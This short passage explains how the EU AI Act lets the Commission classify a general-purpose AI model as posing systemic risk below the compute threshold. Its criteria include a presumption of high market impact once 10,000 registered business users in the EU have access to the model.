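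Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, and the criteria include how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. That would cover a modest model that thousands of companies had built into their products, where one fault could affect all their customers at once.
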